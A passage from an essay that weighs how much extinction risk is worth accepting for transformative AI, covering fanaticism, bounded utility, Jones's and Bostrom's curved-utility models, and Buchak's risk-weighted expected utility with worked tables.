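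Russell gives a simple version of the argument, and Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, works through it in tables. It fits a 99% risk of doom well. Say that refusing adds 1 unit of good for certain, while accepting adds 101 units with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Far away there is a planet that nobody on Earth can influence. In exactly the 1% of cases where the gamble would succeed, the planet holds nothing of value. In the remaining cases it holds anything from 1 to 100 units, each with probability 0.99%. The total for Earth and planet together is then:

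| Total good | Probability if people refuse | Probability if people accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

Accepting moves a 0.01% chance from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better than refusing. If the planet shouldn't affect the choice, then accepting is also better without the planet. The same argument leads to fanaticism, the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is worth accepting if the prize is big enough.

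The planet's fortunes match the gamble implausibly closely. In Wilkinson's own version, the background value is independent of the gamble. It is the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which people are so uncertain about that it could be hugely good or hugely bad. Because the range is so wide, one sure extra unit rarely lifts the total past any particular level, and a small chance of a vast prize does so more often. Accepting the gamble is then at least as likely as refusing it to reach any given level of total good, and more likely to reach some levels. A critic of fanaticism who would refuse the gamble on its own must therefore accept it once the total includes the value of ancient Egypt. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection.

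The Indology objection moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, which scholars know less about. Suppose decades of research would settle exactly how good life there was. The critic knows that, whatever the research found, the gamble would then look no better than refusing. Yet until the research is done, the critic must say the gamble is better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. The problem may also arise in practice. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that real uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to produce the effect for chances of success as low as one in a billion, far below the 1% in the AI gamble.

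### Russell's reply

Russell does not say that fanaticism is false. The trouble is that the principles behind these arguments, stated in full generality, contradict it.

The principle that distant, unaffected events never change which option is better leads to a contradiction when the possible gain has no upper limit. Suppose an ordinary lottery creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and a stingy lottery has the same odds but always creates one life fewer. The principle then implies that two ordinary lotteries, one here and one in another galaxy, are better than two stingy ones. But an extra coin flip can tie both stingy lotteries to the result of one ordinary lottery. On heads, the nearby stingy lottery creates one life and the distant one creates twice the ordinary result, minus one. On tails, they swap. Each stingy lottery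 still has the correct odds, but together they always create exactly twice the ordinary result. Two ordinary lotteries run on the same coin flips create the same total. The principle therefore implies that one pair of lotteries is better than another with identical outcomes, which is impossible.

The Indology objection has the same weakness. It assumes that one option is no better than another if it would look no better whatever people learned. But fanaticism implies that some lotteries, such as the St. Petersburg game, are better than any result they could produce. If one of two such lotteries is slightly more generous, it is the better one. Yet once its result is known, that result is a finite prize and no better than the other lottery before it is drawn. So fanatics also prefer an option that would look no better whatever they learned, which is the kind of judgement Wilkinson calls irrational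 in their critics.

Restricted principles avoid these contradictions. If the rule about distant events covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent and still yields fanaticism. The example gamble has two outcomes, so the restricted rule would cover it. But Russell thinks nobody has given a reason to believe the restricted rule that isn't equally a reason to believe the general one, which is inconsistent. Russell ends undecided. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replies that the premises of an Egyptology argument can survive this objection.

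Even if Wilkinson is entirely right about fanaticism, that would not settle whether to take the AI gamble. As a commenter on an online *Summary* of the 2022 paper pointed out, fanaticism implies only that some prize is big enough, not that any particular prize is. A fanatic could think that 1,400 years, or even 10²³ people, is too small a prize to justify a 97% risk of doom. Accepting that much risk for those prizes requires maximizing expected value, or something close to it.

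### Can people just ignore tiny probabilities?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes that people round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake. They could then ignore the speculative physics and the devil's last ticket. But the rule doesn't prevent them from accepting a 99% or 97% risk of doom, because a 1% or 3% chance of survival is far too large to round down. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, a person who otherwise maximizes expected value will still accept a 99.99% risk for a large enough prize.

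The proposal does not clearly stop extreme caution either. If the risk of doom is 20%, it is far too large to ignore, so lowering it by even one part in a billion counts. To ignore such a small reduction, people would have to apply the cut-off to the chance that their own action makes the difference. Many small contributions might then each count for nothing, even if together they removed most of the risk.

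Ignoring every outcome below some probability would also leave nothing to compare, because any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but a sharp threshold remains. Creating one life with a probability just above the threshold is then at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

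One of Monton's reasons does bear on AI. The usual case for expected value is that it works out well over many repetitions, but a person lives only once and may never see the average. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on many separate decisions by different people, so the luck evens out across them. That reply is fair for charitable donations but much weaker for launching a superintelligence, because everyone shares the same outcome and a loss leaves nobody to try again.

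### Putting a ceiling on utility

If utility is bounded, meaning it has a finite maximum, the break-even risk can never exceed one minus the share of that maximum that people already get by refusing. If 40 years of life give half the maximum, nobody should accept a risk above 50%, even for eternal life. The economist Charles Jones finds a comparable limit for infinite consumption. But a finite maximum does not by itself make people cautious. If 40 years give only a hundredth of it, the limit is 99%.

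The ceiling also restrains the cautious fanatic. If the whole future is worth at most a million times some present good, then lowering the risk of extinction by less than one in a million isn't worth giving up that good. In the double-or-nothing bet, a player must stop once the existing Earths are worth more than 51% of the maximum value. Giving bad outcomes a fixed extra weight has no such effect, because a large enough prize still outweighs them.

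Bounded utility also has a theoretical advantage. Russell notes that people who maximise a bounded utility function never have to rank a lottery above every one of its possible results, and never make a choice knowing that they would reverse it whatever they learned next.

Setting an upper limit on value leads to bizarre risk aversion near that limit, even when the odds are fifty-fifty. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion years of happy life come very close to the maximum value. One toss of a fair coin gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Under their assumption, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

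A ceiling on the total good in the universe also makes the importance of our choices depend on what happens in remote places. If distant galaxies are already full of flourishing life, the total is near its maximum and nothing people do here matters much. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty wouldn't become trivial just because things went well in another galaxy long ago. With such a ceiling, discovering a large number of happy aliens would also make human extinction matter less, which would weaken the case for spending money on AI safety.

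Russell describes a way around this by giving each region its own ceiling and adding the results. Choices here then don't depend on what happens in other galaxies. But once a region is near its ceiling, no further improvement there, however large, can make up for a serious loss elsewhere.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on whose good has an upper limit. It is not absurd to think that one person can gain only so much from living longer, though Beckstead and Thomas doubt it. A limit on the value of additional people is harder to defend. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, quotes Monton's remark that a calculation can always include more orphans, and that each added orphan's well-being matters "just as much" as that of the others. So an upper limit is more plausible on the person-affecting view, where it limits how much risk people should take for longer lives,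 than on the impersonal view, which is the source of the astronomical numbers.

Baker also identifies a problem for people who are unsure whether value is bounded. Some philosophers recommend treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by weighting the stakes under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. Someone who is 99% sure that value is bounded would still give a 1% weight to a theory on which the stakes have no limit, and if the possible future is large enough, that theory would determine their choice.

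## Why does the shape of the utility curve change the answer so much?

Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom both use curved utility functions to evaluate AI but reach very different answers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) finds that with a curvature of 2, people should turn down infinite wealth if it carries more than a 7% risk of doom. With the curvature Bostrom treats as typical, the break-even risk in the example gamble is about 93%.

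Jones applies the utility curve to consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year, while Bostrom applies it to years of life. Both call the curvature γ, but for Jones it measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and for Bostrom how fast extra years do. Someone could care very little about consuming more and still care a great deal about living much longer.

### How long should people run a dangerous AI?

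In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and has a chance δ of killing everyone. The chooser decides how many years, T, to run it. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount, c, every year forever. Expected utility per person is then

e^(−δT) × u(c)/ρ, where c = c₀e^(gT)

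The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and c₀ is consumption today. Dividing u(c), the utility of one year, by the discount rate ρ gives the value of an endless series of such years.

Now consider running the AI for one more year. With probability δ everyone loses the utility of being alive, so the expected loss is δ × u(c). The gain is the extra consumption, g × c, multiplied by what one more unit of consumption is worth, u′(c). The discount rate affects both sides equally and cancels out. The chooser should stop at the level of consumption c* where loss and gain are equal:

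v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a typical US value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so that g/δ is 10. Since v is only 6 today, the chooser should start. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and v rises, and the chooser should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, through the utility function

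u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Jones sets today's consumption to 1 and chooses the constant ū so that v equals 6 at that level. With γ = 1, v is 6 + ln c, and it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of doom |
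|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so the chooser should stop at once under any of these curves. With γ = 1, the chooser should therefore run AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, for 6.7 years if it is 1.5% (a total risk of about 10%), and not at all if it is 2%. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the real figure precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

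The answer also depends on how rich people are. With γ = 2 and a 2% yearly risk, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all. Someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for about five years, at a total risk of 10%. This is because extra consumption is worth more to them, and they value a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption.

### How much is infinite wealth worth?

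Jones's second model is closer to the example gamble. People either refuse AI for good or launch it once, with a single risk of doom. If they refuse, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. A successful launch brings either 10% growth or, at the extreme, immediate infinite consumption.

When γ is above 1, the utility of a year never exceeds ū, because the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. With γ = 2 this ceiling is 7, and the average American already gets 6. Infinite consumption would add only the last seventh, which on its own could justify a risk of at most 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually supply much of that seventh anyway. It supplies half after discounting, so the break-even risk is 7.1%.

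| γ | Share of maximum utility people have today | Break-even risk for infinite consumption | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 86% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 92% | 2.6% | 27% |

(The rows for 1.25 and 1.5 come from putting those values into Jones's formula.)

Infinite consumption is hardly better than fast growth once γ reaches 2. For 10% growth without longer lives, the break-even risks are 35% at γ = 1.01, 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3.

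Jones emphasises whether γ is above 1. If it is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. But utility also has a ceiling in the first row of the table, and the break-even risk there is still 93%, because people today have only 6% of the maximum utility.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a related model with values of γ from 0.7 to 2, and favors those above 1. It concludes that a planner acting for humanity might forgo transformative AI if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. This result holds unless utility is unbounded. The paper's utility function differs slightly from Jones's. It measures consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and a year at that minimum has zero utility, the same as death.

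The most risk that this function could ever justify is the break-even risk for infinite consumption. If people now consume ten times the minimum and γ = 2, they already have nine tenths of the maximum utility. Growiec and Prettner assume that without an AI takeover consumption would grow by 1.75% a year, and with a discount rate of 2% this growth would supply almost half of the missing tenth. The break-even risk is then about 5%, compared with about 22% if γ = 1.5. If people instead consume 100 times the minimum, these limits fall to 0.5% and 7%. So the result depends on the minimum as well as on γ.

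Growiec and Prettner also allow for doom that comes later, for example because an AI with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change. Discounting gives a late extinction little weight. On the figures just used, with γ = 2 and consumption at ten times the minimum, infinite consumption would be worth accepting even if it were certain to end in everyone's death about 150 years later. Anyone who finds that monstrous is objecting to the 2% discount rate, since a higher γ would only lengthen the delay needed to make the trade acceptable.

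### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

In the last column of the table, halving the death rate raises the break-even risk from 7.1% to 30% at γ = 2. In Jones's model, the value of a life is the utility of each year multiplied by the number of years, with later years discounted. More consumption raises only the utility of each year, which has a ceiling, but there is no ceiling on the number of years that longer life can add.

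With a 1% death rate and 1% discounting, a person's future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 full years. If AI halves the death rate, that future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 full years. This gain alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, whatever the value of γ. Infinite consumption then adds only a few percentage points. Jones describes gains in life expectancy as "in the same units" as existential risk.

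This explains most of the gap between Jones and Bostrom. If we put the lifespans from the example gamble into Jones's model, so that AI turns 40 years into 1,400, longer life alone justifies a risk of 69%. Without discounting, the figure is 97%, the same as under expected value. Apart from discounting, Jones values a person's thousandth year as much as the tenth, and is therefore less risk-averse than Bostrom about length of life.

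Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the break-even risk in this model. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years, lowering the discount rate cuts the break-even risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because doom destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. Part of that jump comes from assuming a constant birth rate, under which longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

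These large figures all come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Jones's models leave out the option of waiting, though he notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension, as Bostrom summarises it, adds economic growth without AI and lets pauses or investment make AI safer.

The effect of allowing a pause is easy to see in Jones's second model. Suppose the risk is 50% today, research removes a tenth of what remains each year, and success brings infinite consumption but no longer life. The best waits are then:

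| γ | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 11 years | 15% |
| 2 | 36 years | 1.1% |
| 3 | 57 years | 0.1% |

When the goal was to maximize expected years of life, the same risk and the same progress gave a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19%. The waits here are much longer at higher curvature because people are already close to the utility ceiling and ordinary growth keeps bringing them closer, so they lose little by delaying infinite wealth. If AI would also halve the death rate, the best wait at γ = 2 falls from 36 years to 22, and the launch risk rises to about 5%.

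### What if extra years are worth less and less?

Bostrom applies the curve to the years themselves, with the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the amount of life a person still has to come. In the example gamble, refusing is worth 40^(1−γ) and accepting is worth (1 − p) × 1,400^(1−γ), if we leave out the factor they share. Doom leaves no years and adds nothing. The two are equal when

p = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

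The break-even risk is 97% at γ = 0. Bostrom uses values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35, which give break-even risks from 95% down to 90%. At γ = 0.5 it is 83%, and it then falls quickly to 30% at 0.9 and 3.5% at 0.99.

At γ = 1, the acceptable risk of dying at once is zero. Utility is then the logarithm of the years left, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of immediate death, however small, outweighs the prospect of living 1,400 years or even a million. The same holds for every higher γ. Someone with this utility function would also refuse to cross a road, so it cannot be a good description of how people value their lives. The problem is the utility it assigns to death, which we can change without making the curve flatter.

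One way is to count the years a person has already lived. Take a 30-year-old, roughly the median person alive today. Doom now would mean a life of 30 years in total, refusing AI means 70, and success means 1,430. None of these is zero, so even a steeply curved function gives a sensible answer:

| γ | Break-even risk, counting only years to come | Break-even risk for a 30-year-old, counting the whole life |
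|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 81% |
| 1 | 0% | 78% |
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 18% |

The choice between counting the years ahead and counting total lifespan hardly matters at Bostrom's values of γ, but at γ = 1 it makes the difference between accepting a 78% risk and accepting none. It isn't obvious which is right. A person deciding whether to have an operation normally thinks about the years ahead. But Bostrom considers total lifespan when he discusses fairness between people, and he finds it a more plausible measure of how fortunate someone is than the years they have already had.

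Jones avoids the problem differently. His curve applies to what living people consume, and death is a separate state with a utility of zero. With γ above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without a correction every life would count as worse than death. The constant ū raises the whole curve enough that an ordinary life has a positive value. Jones can therefore use a γ of 2 or 3 without concluding that no risk is ever acceptable.

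The constant has odd consequences at low consumption. A curve that matches a value of six years' consumption per year of life must cross zero somewhere, and below that point a year of life counts as worse than no life at all. The crossing is at about $100 of consumption a year with γ = 1, about $5,700 with γ = 2 and about $11,000 with γ = 3. Many people in poorer countries live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones could reply that the curve only has to be right from the average American's consumption upwards, since AI would move people into that range. That is a fair defence of the break-even risks for rich countries, but it also means that nobody should use the γ = 3 curve to decide how much risk is acceptable to the world's poor.

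### Why curvature changes Bostrom's waits so little

For waiting times, Bostrom combines the curve with a 3% discount rate and assumes that life after AI is twice as good as life now. With a risk of 50% today, the best waits are:

| γ | Best wait if research removes 10% of the risk a year | Risk at that launch | Best wait if research removes 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 years | 25% | none |
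| 0.15 | 7.7 years | 22% | 1 year |
| 0.26 | 8.4 years | 21% | 4.4 years |
| 0.35 | 9.0 years | 19% | 7.1 years |

With fairly fast progress and a 50% starting risk, going from no curvature to Bostrom's highest value lengthens the best wait by a little over two years. With a 20% starting risk, the same change raises the best wait from zero to 1.9 years. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

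A mild curve makes little difference here, partly because the other assumptions keep the ratio between the two outcomes small. After discounting, and with quality of life doubled, a successful launch is worth about 65 years of life at present quality, and refusing to launch is worth about 18. The ratio is under 4, compared with 35 in the example gamble. For a choice between launching now and never launching, a γ of 0.26 lowers the break-even risk from 72% to 61%.

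In the last column, slow progress turns an immediate launch into a wait of up to seven years, but those years add very little safety. At γ = 0.26, the risk falls only from 50% to 47.9% during the 4.4-year wait. Even when research removes just 0.1% of the risk each year, the best wait is 1.9 years, and the risk at the end is still 49.9%. People wait mostly because Bostrom's function is extremely steep near zero, which makes the first few years of remaining life so valuable that they are worth securing before taking the gamble. This effect would almost disappear if the function counted years already lived.

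The waits are also longer because Bostrom applies the curve to the average amount of life that follows a successful or failed launch, rather than to each person's own lifespan. The curve therefore adds caution about an AI catastrophe but not about people dying of other causes, such as heart attacks, before the launch.

Bostrom checks the results with a different curve, an exponential one that levels off at a ceiling. At medium curvature, it gives a wait of 7.4 years in the main case, compared with 8.4 under the original curve. In the undiscounted example gamble, it gives a break-even risk of 85%. Making the prize infinite hardly changes that, because 40 years provide only about 15% of the maximum utility.

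### What is the evidence for each value?

Bostrom takes the range for years of life from health economics. Researchers typically find that the value people place on a length of life rises with its duration to the power of 0.65 to 0.85. Subtracting the power from 1 gives a γ of 0.15 to 0.35. One of the studies he cites, by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues in 2006, found that a power function predicted people's answers best overall.

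This is direct evidence about the right good, but a curve that fits choices between ordinary lifespans may not hold at the 1,400 years in the example gamble. Some people think that years beyond about 70 add little to a life, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On that view, the prize in the gamble is almost worthless unless life also gets better. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view are thinking of illness and loneliness in old age, which successful AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people still value their lives, but it is little evidence of how much they would value them after 800 years.

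There is far more research on consumption, but it bears less directly on the question. Growiec and Prettner cite several empirical studies and report that most of the estimates are above 1. But much of this work measures other things, such as how willing people are to shift consumption between years. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it isn't obvious this willingness should determine how much extinction risk humanity accepts, and they call the area "uncharted territory". They also point out that an individual may reasonably run a risk that a species should not, because a person who dies can leave children behind.

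Jones also prefers a γ above 1 because, if γ is 1 or lower, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and most people would agree. But that is a judgement about the gamble itself, so anyone who picks γ because it leads to a cautious answer cannot then cite γ as independent support for caution. We also can't determine from the available data how much people would gain from being 55 times richer than the average American, and that part of the curve matters most when γ = 1.

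Readers can check the figures for years of life against their own preferences. Suppose someone with 40 years left could take a pill that either doubles those years or kills them immediately. With γ = 0.26, they should accept a risk of death of up to 40%. With 0.35, Bostrom's highest value, they should still accept 36%. Both risks seem high. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a γ of about 0.85, if curved utility fully explains their reluctance. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes slightly more than five doublings, and with this kind of function they would accept the same 10% risk for each doubling, so their break-even risk for the example gamble is about 42%. For someone who would accept at most a 1% risk from the pill, it is about 5%.

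## What if bad outcomes simply count for more?

Someone who values the later years fully may still refuse the doubling pill because, like Sheila the birdwatcher, they give the bad outcome extra weight. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility expresses this attitude as a formula.

### From probabilities to weights

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, scores a gamble from the bottom up. The chooser is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each step up to a better outcome then adds something, depending on the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility multiplies the step by that probability. Buchak multiplies it by R of that probability, where R is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R never falls as the probability rises. For three outcomes with utilities u1 ≤ u2 ≤ u3 and probabilities p1, p2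 and p3, the score is

u1 + R(p2 + p3) × (u2 − u1) + R(p3) × (u3 − u2)

If R(x) = x, the calculation is the same as expected utility. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x^k, where any k above 1 gives bad outcomes extra weight. With k = 2, a 50% chance of doing better gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of doom, a 30% chance that people keep their current 40 years, and a 50% chance that they live 1,400 years. If every year is worth the same, the expected value is 712 years. With k = 2, the weight on doom rises from 0.20 to 0.36 and the weight on success falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so the score is 0.64 × 40 + 0.25 × 1,360, or about 366.

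Someone who uses these weights still believes that the chance of doom is 20%. For Buchak, R measures how willing a person is to risk something worse for a chance of something better, and it is neither a belief nor a desire. She thinks no single R is rationally required.

### Refusing and waiting

In the example gamble, the two choices score the same when (1 − p)^k × 1,400 = 40, so the break-even risk is

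p = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1/k)

| k | Sure years worth as much as a coin flip between 100 years and none | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 35 | 91% |
| 2 | 25 | 83% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30% |

Pettigrew describes a k of 1.5 as moderate, and Sheila needs a k of only about 1.03 to choose the safe reserve. The break-even risk falls to 50% only when k reaches about 5, and a person with that k would give up a coin flip for 100 years of life in exchange for three certain years. Very few people are that cautious. As k grows without limit, the break-even risk approaches zero and the rule approaches maximin.

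Those figures are about refusing for good. The effect on waiting depends on which deaths get the extra weight. Take the usual case, with a 50% risk today and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

| k | Best wait if all causes of death get extra weight | Best wait if only an AI catastrophe does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 2 | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 9.5 years | 18.5 years |

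A person thinking about their own lifespan can miss out on the 1,400 years by dying in the launch or by dying of a heart attack before it. Giving early death extra weight makes both possibilities worse, so the best launch date hardly changes. A government might instead look at the average for the whole population, where heart attacks are a predictable loss and only the launch is a gamble. With k = 3, it would wait about twice as long and launch at a risk of 7% instead of 19%.

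### Why the example gamble can't tell the two kinds of risk aversion apart

The 83% at k = 2 is also the break-even risk that a curved utility function gives at γ = 0.5. This is not a coincidence. Under risk weighting, a chance q of x years and otherwise nothing scores q^k × x. Taking the k-th root of every score leaves their order unchanged and turns this one into q × x^(1/k). That is the expected utility of the same gamble for someone with a power utility function, provided that

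1 − γ = 1/k

So when a gamble offers either a single prize or nothing, a person with k = 2 and a person with γ = 0.5 make the same choices. Bostrom's range for γ, 0.15 to 0.35, corresponds to k between about 1.2 and 1.5.

The match holds however many years successful AI brings. If it brings ten times as many, success is worth ten times as much to the person with k = 2 but only 3.2 times as much to the person with γ = 0.5. Yet both will now accept a chance of success 3.2 times smaller.

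Using γ = 0.5 and using k = 2 give different results when the worst outcome isn't zero. If a 30-year-old counts the years already lived, the break-even risk at γ = 0.5 rises from 83% to 91%. At k = 2 it stays at 83%, because adding 30 years to every outcome doesn't change the differences between them. The results also differ when there is a middle outcome. The three-outcome launch is worth 366 certain years to the person with k = 2 and about 425 to the person with γ = 0.5.

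### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence that people do more than curve their utilities comes from two choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, sets them out as draws of a number from 1 to 100. The first choice is between a sure million and a gamble, and the second is between two long shots:

| Number drawn | Sure million | Gamble | Long shot at $1 million | Long shot at $5 million |
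|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the long shot at $5 million in the second, but no utility function fits both. In each choice, the bottom row is the same for both options, so it cancels out and leaves the same comparison in both choices. Taking the sure million implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), while taking the long shot implies that it is smaller.

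Risk weighting fits both choices. Let the three sums have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let k be 2. The sure million scores 1, and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.990. Of the two long shots, the 11% chance of the million scores 0.11², or 0.012, and the 10% chance of the larger prize scores 2 × 0.1², or 0.020. With this R, a fall from certainty to 99% reduces the weight almost ten times as much as a fall from 11% to 10%.

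Buchak says most people choose this way, but fewer than half did in the studies she describes. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) gives the share as 40% in a 1968 experiment by MacCrimmon and 14 out of 38 people in a 2003 study by Oliver, who used health outcomes instead of money. People may also choose this way for other reasons. The philosopher James Joyce thinks that they overrate losses, and that a guaranteed million makes ending up with nothing feel like a loss. Seven of Oliver's participants explained both of their choices. Two gave reasons that suggest risk weighting, two gave reasons closer to Joyce's explanation, and three gave a mix. Seven people are too few to settle the question, but their answers suggest that some of them think as Buchak describes.

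Caution about small bets is also hard to explain with curvature. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, however rich they are, turns down a coin flip that would lose them $100 or win them $110. If curvature alone explains this, they must also turn down any coin flip that could lose them $1,000, however much they could win. Hardly anyone would refuse all such bets. With risk weighting, a k of 1.08 explains refusing the small bet, and the same k gives a break-even risk of 96% in the AI gamble. Caution about small bets is therefore poor evidence for refusing AI.

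### The case against the rule

Anyone who makes the usual Allais choices violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same. Under a related rule, the sure-thing principle, people should ignore any circumstances in which their options have the same result. These principles seem harmless, and dropping them has strange effects when people make several choices in a row.

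Someone with k = 2 would launch an AI that has a 78% risk of doom, because launching scores 0.22² × 1,400, or about 68, and not launching scores 40. Suppose instead that engineers can first run a safety test, which the AI has a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, the risk of doom is 78%, and if it fails, launching would certainly kill everyone. Launching only after a pass gives a 39% chance of doom, a 50% chance of 40 years and an 11% chance of 1,400 years. That scores 0.61² × 40 + 0.11² × 1,360, or about 31, which is less than 40. So before the test this person thinks it best never to launch, even though they will want to launch if the AI passes.

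Without the test, the overall risk is 89%, so they would refuse to launch and keep their 40 years. With the test, they can foresee that they would launch after a pass, and they rate that prospect at only 31 years. They would therefore give up as many as eight years of life to stop anyone from running a free safety test. Nobody who maximizes expected utility would do this, however curved their utility function. Giving up those years is plainly a mistake, because it leaves them with 32 when they could have let the test go ahead, ignored the result and kept all 40. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues more generally that preferences like these can lead people to a strategy worse than some alternative in every possible state of the world.

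Buchak answers a similar objection from Joyce about a bettor called Jacob, who has k = 2 and values each extra dollar equally. One bookmaker sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.3. Another will buy the same ticket for 50 cents. Jacob judges each offer separately. The ticket is worth only 9 cents to him, so he doesn't buy it. He would want at least 51 cents to sell a ticket he doesn't have, because he would owe $1 if it won, so he turns down the second offer too. He therefore misses a certain profit of 40 cents.

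Buchak replies that Jacob shouldn't judge the two offers separately. If he knows both are coming, he should compare whole plans, see that buying and then selling is best, and carry out that plan. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he may miss the profit, but he never knowingly turns down free money.

This reply works well for Jacob. In the safety test, the best plan is to refuse the gamble whatever the result, and a person who can be trusted to keep to that plan has no reason to pay. But after a pass they have to turn down a gamble that they would have accepted if nobody had planned a test. Their only reason to refuse is that the AI might have failed, and by then they know it didn't. Buchak's defenders need to explain why that possibility should still matter. In a separate reply to Briggs and Pettigrew, Buchak grants that the theory has some drawbacks.

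Another objection is about what counts as an outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that the rule applies to final outcomes, but a million dollars is a gamble on how life will go. When they replace each sum with a spread of possible utilities, it is hard to get the Allais choices from the rule. Buchak answers that people take the sums at face value in a thought experiment, and that the rule fits the choices again if the spreads are more realistic and lopsided. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, reject both answers.

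The example gamble raises the same issue, because 1,400 years is only an average. The variation doesn't change the break-even risk in Bostrom's model, since lifespans without AI vary in the same proportion. But for someone certain to live exactly 40 more years without AI, the break-even risk at k = 2 would be 76% instead of 83%.

### Why fanaticism survives

Giving bad outcomes extra weight raises the prize needed to justify an extreme gamble, but it doesn't prevent fanaticism. The prize that justifies a 99% risk of doom rises from 4,000 years under expected value to 400,000 with k = 2 and 40 million with k = 3, but some prize is always big enough. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, this is because a prize y with probability p scores R(p) × u(y), and if u has no ceiling, the score can grow without limit while R(p) stays fixed.

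Even extreme caution doesn't stop someone from swapping the devil's tickets. For someone with k = 100, each swap lowers the probability slightly, which multiplies the weight by about 0.90. The new ticket offers ten times the years, so it scores about nine times as much as the old one. They would make all 50,000 swaps and almost certainly die that night.

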